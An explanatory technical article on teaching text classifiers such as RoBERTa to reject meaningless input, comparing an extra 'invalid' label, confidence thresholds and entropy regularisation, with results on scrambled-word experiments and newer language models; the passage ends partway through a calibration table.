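# Teaching text classifiers to reject invalid input: an extra "invalid" label, confidence thresholds and entropy regularisation

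## What is an invalid text, and what are the three ways of catching it?

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. A film review classifier, for instance, chooses between "positive" and "negative". In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and there are three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither applies.

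Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, take an example from MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs. The premise is "In reviewing this history, it's important to make some crucial distinctions." The hypothesis is "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past." Their classifier is RoBERTa, one of the BERT family of networks, which first learn to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. They then trained RoBERTa on MNLI. It correctly labels the pair entailment, with probability 0.99. Sorting the words of the hypothesis alphabetically gives "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the." RoBERTa still labels the pair entailment, with probability 0.97.

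No label is correct for the sorted pair. Even neutral is wrong, because it describes a sentence whose truth the premise leaves open, and the sorted string is not a sentence. Gupta and colleagues define a destructive transformation as a change π to an input x after which f(π(x)) is undefined, where f is the function that gives every input of the task its true label. They use nine such transformations, including alphabetical sorting. The result is an invalid text, to which none of the task's labels can apply because it is ill-formed or meaningless.

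### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

For each of its K labels a classifier computes a score z, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. Suppose the scores are 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

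Subtracting 10 from all three scores shrinks each exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The output can therefore show that one label fits better than the others, but never that none of them fits. The closest the classifier can come to rejecting a pair is to give each label a probability of one third, which is also the correct output for a valid pair when the three labels are equally likely.

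Even this near-refusal is rare. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes this to the exponential, which turns small differences between scores into large differences between probabilities. In the example above, raising the top score from 4 to 6 raises its probability from 0.936 to 0.991. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit a probability of 91% on average.

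Training does little to help. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.07 if entailment is correct and 4.07 if contradiction is. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the labelled examples, and the loss approaches zero only as the correct label's probability approaches one. Every training example has one of the K labels and none is a scrambled sentence, so giving a scrambled sentence a high probability never raises the training loss.

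Two numbers summarise how decided an output is. Confidence is the highest of the K probabilities, 0.936 in the example, and it cannot fall below 1/K. Entropy takes all the labels into account:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K labels are equally probable. The example has an entropy of 0.27, and the maximum for three labels is 1.10.

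A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 900 of every 1,000 predictions it makes with confidence 0.9 should be right. This definition assumes that each input has a right answer. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on MNLI and still assign labels to alphabetised word lists with confidence 0.97, because calibration on valid pairs doesn't constrain its confidence on other inputs. Gupta and colleagues want confidence on invalid text to be near 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

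### Unusual inputs that are not invalid

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data. Invalid text is one kind of out-of-distribution input, and a method that catches it may also catch inputs that a classifier should keep.

Well-formed text on another subject is the most common case in the literature. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates background shift, where the subject or style changes but the labels still apply, from semantic shift, where the new input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data. Book reviews given to a film-review classifier are an example of background shift. Rejecting such input can be unnecessary, since a RoBERTa classifier trained on film-review sentences labelled 94.4% of Yelp business reviews correctly, against 93.8% of film-review sentences. A request for meal vouchers sent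 to a flight-booking system is an example of semantic shift. Like the sorted hypothesis, the request has no correct label, but it is sensible, and the system's designers could add a label for it.

Valid text can also be ambiguous. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators relabel 500 MNLI pairs and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own. An average of 1.5 labels per pair remained after the annotators reviewed their own work. The pairs came from a set picked for disagreement, so this figure does not describe MNLI as a whole. In one pair, the premise mentions newspaper preprints at 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price. A third chose contradiction and later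 withdrew it, although two of the others had accepted the explanation. A classifier that splits its probability between neutral and contradiction has handled this pair well, but its confidence is low and its entropy high, as they should also be for nonsense. The annotators could also answer "I don't know" when no label seemed suitable, and they did so 331 times, although the text was not scrambled.

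Typing errors can make a text look very unusual without changing its label. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, added simulated typing errors to film-review sentences and MNLI pairs and kept the original labels. At the highest error rate, 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its accuracy on the reviews and 23.7% on MNLI. Misspellings break familiar words into unfamiliar fragments, which made BERT's inputs almost 30% longer. PIXEL, a model that processes text as an image, lost only 3.5% and 7.2% of its accuracy on the same texts, so much of the information about the label must have survived. A method that rejects all unfamiliar text would reject these texts too.

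An attacker can make a much smaller edit, changing a few characters or words to flip the predicted label while a human reader sees the same meaning. The true label doesn't change, so the prediction shouldn't either. Gupta and colleagues want a classifier both to keep its prediction stable under small changes and to reject text after large changes that destroy its meaning. Their paper also cites a 2020 demonstration that an attacker can copy a BERT-like model by collecting its predictions on meaningless inputs.

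### Three ways to reject

Thresholding does not change the training. The classifier computes its K probabilities and rejects the input if a score, usually confidence, falls below a chosen value between 1/K and 1. Gupta and colleagues first apply temperature scaling, which divides the scores that go into the softmax by a constant. A constant of 2 would lower the confidence in the example from 0.936 to 0.736 without changing the winning label. Thresholding needs no invalid examples in training, but Gupta and colleagues used held-out ones to choose the threshold.

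Entropy regularisation changes the training loss. The network trains on valid examples with their labels and on invalid examples without any, and it minimises

cross-entropy on the valid examples − λ × entropy on the invalid examples

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Minimising this loss pushes the output on invalid text towards equal probabilities. (The formula in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* has a plus sign before the entropy, which taken literally would reward certainty on invalid text; the accompanying description makes clear that the aim is the reverse.) A close relative is Outlier Exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It penalises the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the output, on a large set of unrelated examples. Either way the classifier still has only K labels to choose from, so it needs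 a threshold on top before it can reject anything.

The remaining method adds label K+1, "invalid". Training uses ordinary cross-entropy and requires invalid examples with this label. The classifier rejects an input when "invalid" has the highest probability, so there is no threshold to set. The extra label also fixes the defect in the softmax. If "invalid" has a fixed score of 0 and the other three labels score 4, 1 and 0, the probability of "invalid" is 0.017. If the other three score −6, −9 and −10, it is 0.997. Without the extra label, the softmax gives the three labels the same probabilities in both cases.

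*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), calls a rejector "dependent" if it works from the classifier's output and "integrated" if it is part of the classifier. By these definitions, thresholding is dependent and the invalid class is integrated. The survey also describes a separate filter that screens inputs before the classifier runs. Such a filter seems a natural choice for nonsense, but Gupta and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

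### Chow's reject option

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of c. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejection has the lower expected loss exactly when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the value used as an illustration in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a classifier with two labels answers only if one of them has a probability above 0.8. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model, scoring its factual answers so that answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds a set threshold.

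Chow's rule uses the same arithmetic as confidence thresholding, but its p is the true probability of a label for an input that belongs to the task. The rule therefore finds valid inputs on which a mistake is likely. A hypothesis whose words have been sorted alphabetically doesn't belong to the task, so it has no such probability.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for each purpose. For avoiding mistakes on valid inputs, it is Chow's rule. For detecting foreign inputs, the best rule rejects x when the ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x) exceeds a constant, that is, when x is sufficiently more probable among foreign inputs than among valid ones. This second rule does not use the label probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues call the two purposes ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.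 The difference can be hard to see from the notation. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) writes rejection as a new label, but its rule is Chow's threshold, which needs no training examples of that label.

### How to measure rejection

A classifier that rejects everything catches all invalid text but is useless, so evaluating a classifier takes more than one number. The detection rate is the share of invalid inputs that the classifier rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of valid inputs that it rejects. Clean accuracy is the share of valid inputs that it labels correctly, counting each rejection as an error.

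An invented example shows why that last condition matters. A classifier labels 870 of 1,000 valid inputs correctly. With a threshold, it rejects 50 of them, including 30 it had labelled correctly. The false-rejection rate is 5%, and clean accuracy drops from 87% to 84%. Work on abstention often reports selective risk instead, which Terven and colleagues define as the error rate among the answers given. The threshold lowers selective risk from 13% to 11.6% (110 errors in 950 answers). Clean accuracy counts every rejected valid input as an error, so it is the better measure of how much rejection harms performance on ordinary text.

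The share of rejected inputs that are actually valid also depends on how common invalid text is. If 1% of inputs are invalid, a classifier that catches 95% of invalid inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones will reject 95 invalid inputs and 495 valid ones out of 10,000.

When a method produces a score, moving the threshold to catch more invalid inputs also means rejecting more valid ones. Plotting the detection rate against the false-rejection rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) explains that the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly drawn invalid input has a score more indicative of invalidity than a randomly drawn valid one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC averages over thresholds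 that nobody would use, so a method with a good AUROC can still perform badly at the one threshold a working system uses.

Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate, usually 95% (FPR95), but they disagree about which group is "positive". Hendrycks and colleagues count the outliers as positive, so they measure the share of ordinary inputs wrongly rejected when the threshold catches a fixed share of the outliers. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count the ordinary inputs as positive, so they measure the share of outliers wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. The same detector could easily score 30% on one measure and 60% on the other. The AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, swapping the groups and reversing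 the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticises papers for citing one another while switching between the two conventions without saying so. Both conventions were still in use in 2026. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows Liang and colleagues, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts ordinary inputs misclassified as outliers. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) mixes the two, defining outliers as the positive class but fixing the 95% on ordinary inputs. Comparing FPR95 figures across papers therefore requires checking which group the 95% refers to.

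## How do text classifiers respond to meaningless input?

RoBERTa's confident answer to the alphabetised hypothesis was typical of classifiers of its generation. Gupta and colleagues altered whole validation sets in nine ways, and the classifiers usually gave the altered text the same label as the original. The classifiers were fine-tuned encoders, meaning BERT-type networks trained on one task. Fine-tuning was the standard way to build a text classifier in 2021, before large language models took over many of the same tasks.

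Their five datasets cover three tasks. MNLI and SNLI pair premises with hypotheses. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and MRPC contains pairs of sentences collected by Microsoft. In both, each pair is labelled as paraphrases or not. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.

### Nine destructive transformations

Four of the transformations take all the words of a text and change only their order. Sort puts the words in alphabetical order, Reverse puts them back to front, and Shuffle reorders them at random until no pair of neighbouring words from the original remains. CopySort, which works only on tasks with two texts, replaces one text with the alphabetised words of the other.

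Another four start from the trained classifier and keep the tokens (words or word fragments) that most affect its output. Each token i gets the score

t_i · ∇L_i

where t_i is the vector that represents the token in the network and ∇L_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. The score estimates how much the loss would change without the token. One calculation gives the scores of all tokens, whereas deleting them in turn would take one run of the network per token. Drop then deletes the lower-scoring half of the tokens, Replace swaps them for random vocabulary, and Repeat overwrites them with a high-scoring token. CopyOne takes the top token of one text and makes it the whole of the other.

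The last transformation uses phrase-based statistical machine translation (PBSMT), an older technique that learns which phrases tend to go together in paired texts. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate system for each label. One learned only from entailment pairs and "translated" premises into hypotheses. With little training data, its output is mostly ungrammatical, but it contains phrases typical of entailed hypotheses.

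| Transformation | Output | Made from | Judged invalid | Agreement on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | a by-the-numbers do effort enhance franchise … | A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise. | 94.1% | 79.1% |
| Reverse | sector each in same the is principle each to approaches specific | Specific approaches to each principle is the same in each sector. | 95.6% | 76.9% |
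| Shuffle | beginning end no there clear 's continuous is a it and cycle | There is no clear beginning and end, it's a continuous cycle. | 94.2% | 79.4% |
| CopySort | do find have how i i macbook my on operating out system what | the other question in the pair | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Drop | a–n won do to franchise | A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise. | 85.8% | 69.4% |
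| Replace | CBS scare 1966 moviem GS at; 200b; NZ add | old-form moviemaking at its best. | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Repeat | out out i find out what out out i find? | How do I find out what operating system I have? | 100% | 49.7% |
| CopyOne | ora | the other question, which mentions Quora | 100% | 80.4% |
| PBSMT | The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning. | a premise about internal controls | 79.9% | 57.0% |

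Agreement is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same after the transformation. CopySort and CopyOne replace a text entirely, so for these two, agreement is instead the share of pairs that the classifier labels entailment, the usual prediction when two sentences share words.

To check that the outputs were invalid, Gupta and colleagues gave crowd workers 100 outputs of each transformation and 900 untouched sentences. Three workers judged each text, and the majority decided. The workers called 94.8% of the word-order outputs invalid, 94.3% of the gradient-based ones and 79.9% of the translations, against 7.8% of the untouched sentences. About one translation in five was therefore comprehensible, and some of those may well have a correct label. Gupta and colleagues told the workers to call a text invalid if it was unnatural and incomprehensible, but did not ask them separately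 whether its words still indicated the label.

### Agreement and confidence

The classifier in these tests is RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy on valid text | Confidence on valid text | Confidence on invalid text | Agreement after Sort | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| SNLI | 90.9 | 98.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 33.3 |
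| QQP | 90.7 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 88.3 | 50.0 |
| MRPC | 89.5 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 50.0 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 50.0 |

Agreement is generally highest when only the word order changes and lower when words disappear. Confidence differs little between the two cases. Repeat changes half of the MNLI predictions, but mean confidence on the inputs it produces is still 90.5%, so the classifier often assigns the new label with as much confidence as the old one.

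People did far worse than the classifiers on the same kind of input. Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to try to reconstruct 450 transformed MNLI pairs and then label them. The workers labelled 35% correctly, compared with 77% of untouched pairs. On film reviews, their accuracy fell from 83% to 49%. Both results on invalid text are close to guessing, but they pool all the transformations, so we can't tell from them how well people label text that is merely shuffled.

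The choice of network made little difference, with average agreement on MNLI between about 67% and 76% for all eleven networks compared. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa scored about two points worse than the small ones. The worst result came from a version of ESIM, an older network that processes words one after another, so sequential processing did not help either.

### Removing words one at a time

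In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) had found similar behaviour in networks older than BERT. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word from an input, stopping when another deletion would change the prediction. A word's importance is how much the predicted answer's probability falls when the word is removed, which they too estimate from the gradient.

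One example comes from SQuAD, a reading test in which the network answers a question by marking part of a paragraph. Here the paragraph says that the Panthers, an American football team, trained at San Jose State and that another team, the Broncos, trained at Stanford University. The network marks "Stanford University" at every step. Its two confidence values are for the beginning and the end of the marked answer.

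| Word removed | Question that remains | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| none | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
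| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

After the first deletion, a reader can no longer tell which team the question is about. The network's confidence stays around 0.9 for another four deletions and falls only when "Where" is deleted.

A wider search that follows several possible deletions at once shortened SNLI hypotheses to 1.5 words on average. In one pair, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The network labels the pair a contradiction. It gives the same label, with a confidence of 0.71, when the hypothesis is just "dancing", although that is closer to following from the premise than to contradicting it.

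Feng and colleagues then showed people 200 examples per task that the network had answered correctly, in full or reduced form. Reducing the text lowered the human score on SQuAD from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% for entailment pairs and from 76.2% to 60.6% for contradictions, but only from 55.4% to 52.7% for neutral pairs. The three reduced figures average 47%, compared with 33% for guessing, so even hypotheses of one or two words carried some information. People also had no clear preference between the reduced texts and texts cut at random to the same length.

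Input reduction searches specifically for inputs that keep the prediction, so it shows that such inputs are easy to find but doesn't measure how often arbitrary nonsense would behave this way. A second SNLI network gave the same label to 81.3% of a sample of reduced pairs, so the effect is not limited to one network. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence and tried to remedy it with training that rewards high entropy on reduced inputs. Overfitting can't be the whole cause, because networks from earlier stages of training gave similar results.

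### Keywords and shared words

Gupta and colleagues attribute their results to spurious correlations, patterns in the training data that predict the label without depending on the sentence's meaning. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed evidence for this in *Out of Order*. They shuffled the words of one sentence in each input that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT classifiers had labelled correctly. On five two-label tasks, between 76% and 89% of the predictions stayed the same.

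Classifiers can give a shuffled film review the same label as the original because they rely on keywords. Pham and colleagues selected reviews whose predicted label stayed the same through five shuffles. They then found the most important word in each review using LIME, which masks words to estimate how much each contributes to a prediction. The review was positive every time a standard word list marked that word as positive, and negative in 94.4% of cases where the list marked it as negative. They conclude that a single word is enough to predict at least 60% of SST-2 labels, assuming that the roughly 43% of top words missing from the list are equally informative.

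Classifiers that compare two texts rely heavily on words the texts share. In a RoBERTa classifier that judges whether a passage answers a question, Pham and colleagues found that 15 of the 144 attention heads (components that link each token to other tokens) link similar words in the two texts wherever they appear. Switching off these 15 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on examples the classifier had labelled correctly, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%.

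The same networks can detect scrambled text when the task requires it. On CoLA, where the classifier decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, shuffling reduced accuracy to 50.7% because the classifiers labelled most shuffled sentences unacceptable, which is the correct answer once the words are out of order. Pre-trained BERT also uses word order. In *What BERT is not* (2019), shuffling an earlier sentence clearly reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting a missing word. Insensitivity to word order therefore seems to come mostly from the fine-tuning tasks, which seldom require it.

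To test their explanation, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on shuffled texts only and tested it on normal ones. On MNLI it scored roughly 85%, about 97% of the ordinary classifier's 87.3%. However, it had already learned from normal English during pre-training. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) largely addresses this limitation by shuffling the pre-training text instead. After fine-tuning on normal text, the resulting networks did almost as well as usual on later tasks, but a network pre-trained without any information about word positions did considerably worse. Because of this drop, a follow-up, *Word Order Does Matter* (2022), examines whether the "shuffled" networks had kept traces of word order after all.

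### Does scrambled text still have a label?

RoBERTa's success when trained on shuffled text is hard to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' claim that their transformations erase any informative signal. If shuffling did that, training on shuffled texts would amount to training on random labels, and accuracy on normal text would be no better than chance. The shuffled texts must have contained most of the information RoBERTa needed to classify normal text.

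A scrambled sentence can have no correct label even if it still contains information about the label of the original sentence.

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) starts from a common view in linguistics, that understanding a sentence means knowing under what conditions it would be true. On this view, a scrambled sentence states nothing and so has no such conditions, and nothing can entail or contradict it. The paper considers three systematic ways a classifier could respond to scrambled sentence pairs: call them all neutral, give equal probability to entailment, contradiction and neutral, or treat them as if they were not scrambled. The networks it tested came closest to the third.

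The best-known figure from "UnNatural Language Inference" is that 98.7% of MNLI pairs have at least one scrambled version that RoBERTa-large labels correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper tested 100 versions of each pair, and a classifier guessing at random would almost certainly label at least one of them correctly. The results for pairs that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly before scrambling are more telling. On average, it gave the correct label to 70.7% of their scrambled versions, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

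Text classifiers can perform well without word order. In *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, Hessel and Schofield (2021) shuffled the words in both the training and test data, so their classifiers never had access to the original order. RoBERTa still scored 81.1% on MNLI, compared with 87.3% on normal text. On QQP, its score fell by only 1.3 points.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, asked whether the original order can be recovered from the words alone. Their program starts from a random order, cuts the text at three to five points and rearranges the pieces. It keeps a new arrangement if GPT-2, an early text-generating model, gives it a higher probability, and stops when it finds no further improvement. They then gave the results to BERT classifiers trained on normal text:

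| Task | Original order | Random order | Recovered order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

The program receives only the shuffled words, so any accuracy it restores must come from information in those words. It cannot always recover the original order. "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" and "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" contain the same words, so no program can tell which of them a shuffled text came from. When people compared recovered Wikipedia sentences of under 20 words with the originals, they found the meaning similar or identical in just over half of cases.

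Humans can sometimes recover the label too. Sinha and colleagues gave two experts 200 scrambled MNLI pairs that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly. One expert scored 58.1%, well above chance, and the other 37.8%. With only two experts, it is hard to say which score is more typical.

The objection is most plausible in sentiment analysis. One of Pham and colleagues' shuffled reviews reads "'s thrilling film are performances the", and most readers would guess correctly that the reviewer liked the film. But in Hessel and Schofield's experiment, RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.8% to 85.5% without word order, a bigger loss than on MNLI. In their diagnostic tests, which use premise–hypothesis pairs, BERT lost all its ability to handle double negation without word order, which may be one reason for the loss on reviews.

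A classifier that keeps its prediction after the words are shuffled may be using real information about the original label, so high agreement is not necessarily a fault. Whether the classifier should reject a scrambled review that it could label correctly depends on what it is for. High confidence is harder to justify. The Repeat transformation leaves only 49.7% of RoBERTa's MNLI predictions unchanged, yet RoBERTa's average confidence on the transformed pairs is 90.5%. RoBERTa was wrong on 12.7% of the original pairs, so it could match the original label on at most 62.4% of the transformed pairs, even if every unchanged prediction were correct and every original error had become a correct answer.

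### What newer models do

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated this kind of experiment in November 2026 with eight large language models, which received instructions instead of task-specific training. They report how much of a model's above-chance accuracy survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on normal text − chance)

A model that falls from 90% to 60% on a task with three labels has an R of 47. After word shuffling, R on MNLI was between 32 and 52 for the six models with published figures. The BERT classifier that Whitammer and colleagues tested on randomly ordered text has an R of 64. The newer models are thus more sensitive to word order on this task, though they keep a good part of their performance. The two experiments differ in some scoring details, so the comparison is only rough.

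The dataset matters more than the size of the model. ANLI is a collection of premise–hypothesis pairs whose writers tried to fool strong classifiers, which leaves fewer accidental clues. On ANLI, shuffling reduced R to between 2 and 26. When all nouns were removed, seven of the language models and a fine-tuned RoBERTa showed a similar contrast, with an R of 36 to 72 on MNLI and 14 to 29 on ANLI. The exception was Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, with 43 and 38. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task and advise caution.

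Large language models might also do well on damaged MNLI pairs because they remember the originals from their training data. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's style, in which a word such as "not" often signals a contradiction, and others avoided such clues. When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (R of 50 to 75) than on the clue-free ones (37 to 57). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested retained more on the clue-free pairs. No model could have memorised these pairs, so clues in the wording explain the results better than memory does, much as Gupta and colleagues had suspected for encoders.

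Shuffled words can also be informative for newer models in quite different tasks. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with the words in random order. The models still reached 62% to 90% accuracy. When random words replaced the original ones, accuracy was below 3%.

Some language models also give most damaged texts the same label, which agreement does not measure. With nouns removed from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single answer to 87% of them, up from 52% on normal text, and for Muse Glimmer 30B the share rose from 63% to 96%. The prompt allowed only "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" as an answer. A classifier that gives every damaged text the same label will have agreement close to chance, which Gupta and colleagues count as good behaviour, even though it has rejected nothing.

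## Why does thresholding confidence miss so much invalid text?

Thresholding misses invalid texts when their confidence scores overlap with those of valid texts. High confidence on invalid text isn't enough to make thresholding fail. If a classifier gave every valid text a confidence of 99% and every invalid text 95%, a threshold of 97% would separate them perfectly. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, the scores overlap so much that thresholding caught only 29% to 58% of invalid texts, depending on the dataset.

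### The maximum-probability baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the rule in 2016 as a baseline for later methods to improve on:

reject x if max_k p_k(x) < θ

They accepted that the highest softmax probability is a poor estimate of how likely a prediction is to be right. But it tends to be lower for mistakes and foreign inputs than for inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and a threshold needs only this difference. Their results on text were mostly good:

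| Training data | Foreign inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur film reviews (IMDB) | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Amateur film reviews (IMDB) | Snippets by professional film critics | 94% | 63% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 5 other subjects | 75% | 65% |
| Reuters news, 6 subjects | 2 other subjects | 92% | 72% |
| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 12 other subjects | 95% | 47% |
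| Newspaper text, labelling each word's part of speech | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| The same | Blog posts | 61% | 93% |

All of these foreign inputs are meaningful text. The blog posts, which are closest in style to the training data, were the hardest to detect.

The classifiers were much simpler than BERT. The one for film reviews averages the word vectors, and the ones for Reuters news use an unordered list of the text's words. Shuffling a text changes neither the average nor the list, so these classifiers give the shuffled text the same output as the original. No threshold on that output can separate the two, and the AUROC for shuffled text would be 50%.

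Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far the output probabilities are from equal, much as entropy does. Its results closely matched those of the highest probability. With two labels, entropy and confidence always rank inputs the same way, because entropy falls steadily as the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1.

### How Gupta and colleagues chose the threshold

Gupta and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data and built a set of invalid texts with equal numbers from each transformation. They then tried every threshold from 1/K to 1 in steps of 0.001, where K is the number of labels (about 670 values for three labels and 500 for two). They chose the threshold with the highest detection rate among those that kept clean accuracy within three percentage points of its original value.

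Raising a threshold never lowers the detection rate, so this procedure amounts to choosing the highest threshold that the tolerance allows. The tolerance limits only the rejection of valid inputs that the classifier labelled correctly, since mislabelled ones already counted as errors.

On the film reviews of SST-2, the chosen threshold lowered clean accuracy from 94.0% to 90.4% and caught 36% of the invalid texts. The loss is slightly above three points because the final test used different data. On QQP, clean accuracy fell by less than half a point, and on MRPC it didn't fall at all. A higher threshold might have caught more invalid text on these two datasets while keeping clean accuracy acceptable. The small amount of data may explain the MRPC result. The training set has fewer than 4,000 pairs, so the threshold search used fewer than 400 valid ones.

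### Overlapping scores

Mean confidence on SST-2 is 99.75% for valid text and 99.13% for invalid text. The second figure already limits what a threshold can do. On average, invalid texts fall 0.87 points short of 100%. If more than half of them fell short by 1.74 points or more, the average shortfall would be above 0.87. A threshold must therefore be at least 98.26% to catch more than half of them. In general, the share of invalid texts whose confidence is at or below θ is at most

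0.87 / (100 − θ)

with θ in percent. A threshold of 90% catches at most 8.7% of them, and one of 95% at most 17.4%. Useful thresholds must lie in the top few points of the scale, where most valid texts lie too.

On QQP, some kinds of nonsense receive higher confidence than valid question pairs. Mean confidence is 98.9% on valid pairs, but 99.2% after Drop, 99.3% after Repeat, 99.6% after Replace and 99.9% after CopyOne, which reduces one question to a single word from the other. This may be because a valid pair contains some evidence for each label, while a CopyOne pair contains one strong clue and nothing against it. Raising the threshold would probably reject valid pairs sooner than pairs altered in these ways. MRPC has the same problem with CopyOne and CopySort.

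The gap between mean confidence on valid and invalid text is 3.6 points on MNLI and 5.9 on SNLI, the two natural language inference datasets. Thresholding caught more than half of the invalid texts on both. On the other three datasets, where the gap is below one point, it caught between 29% and 37%.

Low confidence doesn't reliably identify the least comprehensible text either. On SST-2, the classifier's confidence was lowest, at 98.4%, on the translation system's output, which crowd workers had judged comprehensible more often than the output of any other transformation.

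### Why better calibration is not a cure

Since the classifiers are overconfident, calibrating them looks like an obvious remedy. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. The uncalibrated MNLI classifier has an ECE of 0.11, which matches the difference between its mean confidence (98.3%) and its accuracy (87.3%). Computing accuracy requires correct labels, which nonsense lacks, so the ECE covers only valid text and can improve without any change in how the classifier treats nonsense.

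Gupta and colleagues tested three calibration methods on MNLI. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly mixed labels. At their setting of 0.1, the target is 0.933 for the correct label and 0.033 for each of the other two. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, by (1 − p)², so an example with p = 0.9 counts for only 1% of its usual loss. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant T, which they set to 3.21 using held-out valid data.

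| Method | ECE | Agreement, word-order changes | Agreement, gradient-based changes | Agreement, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 82.4% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.06 | 81.9% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
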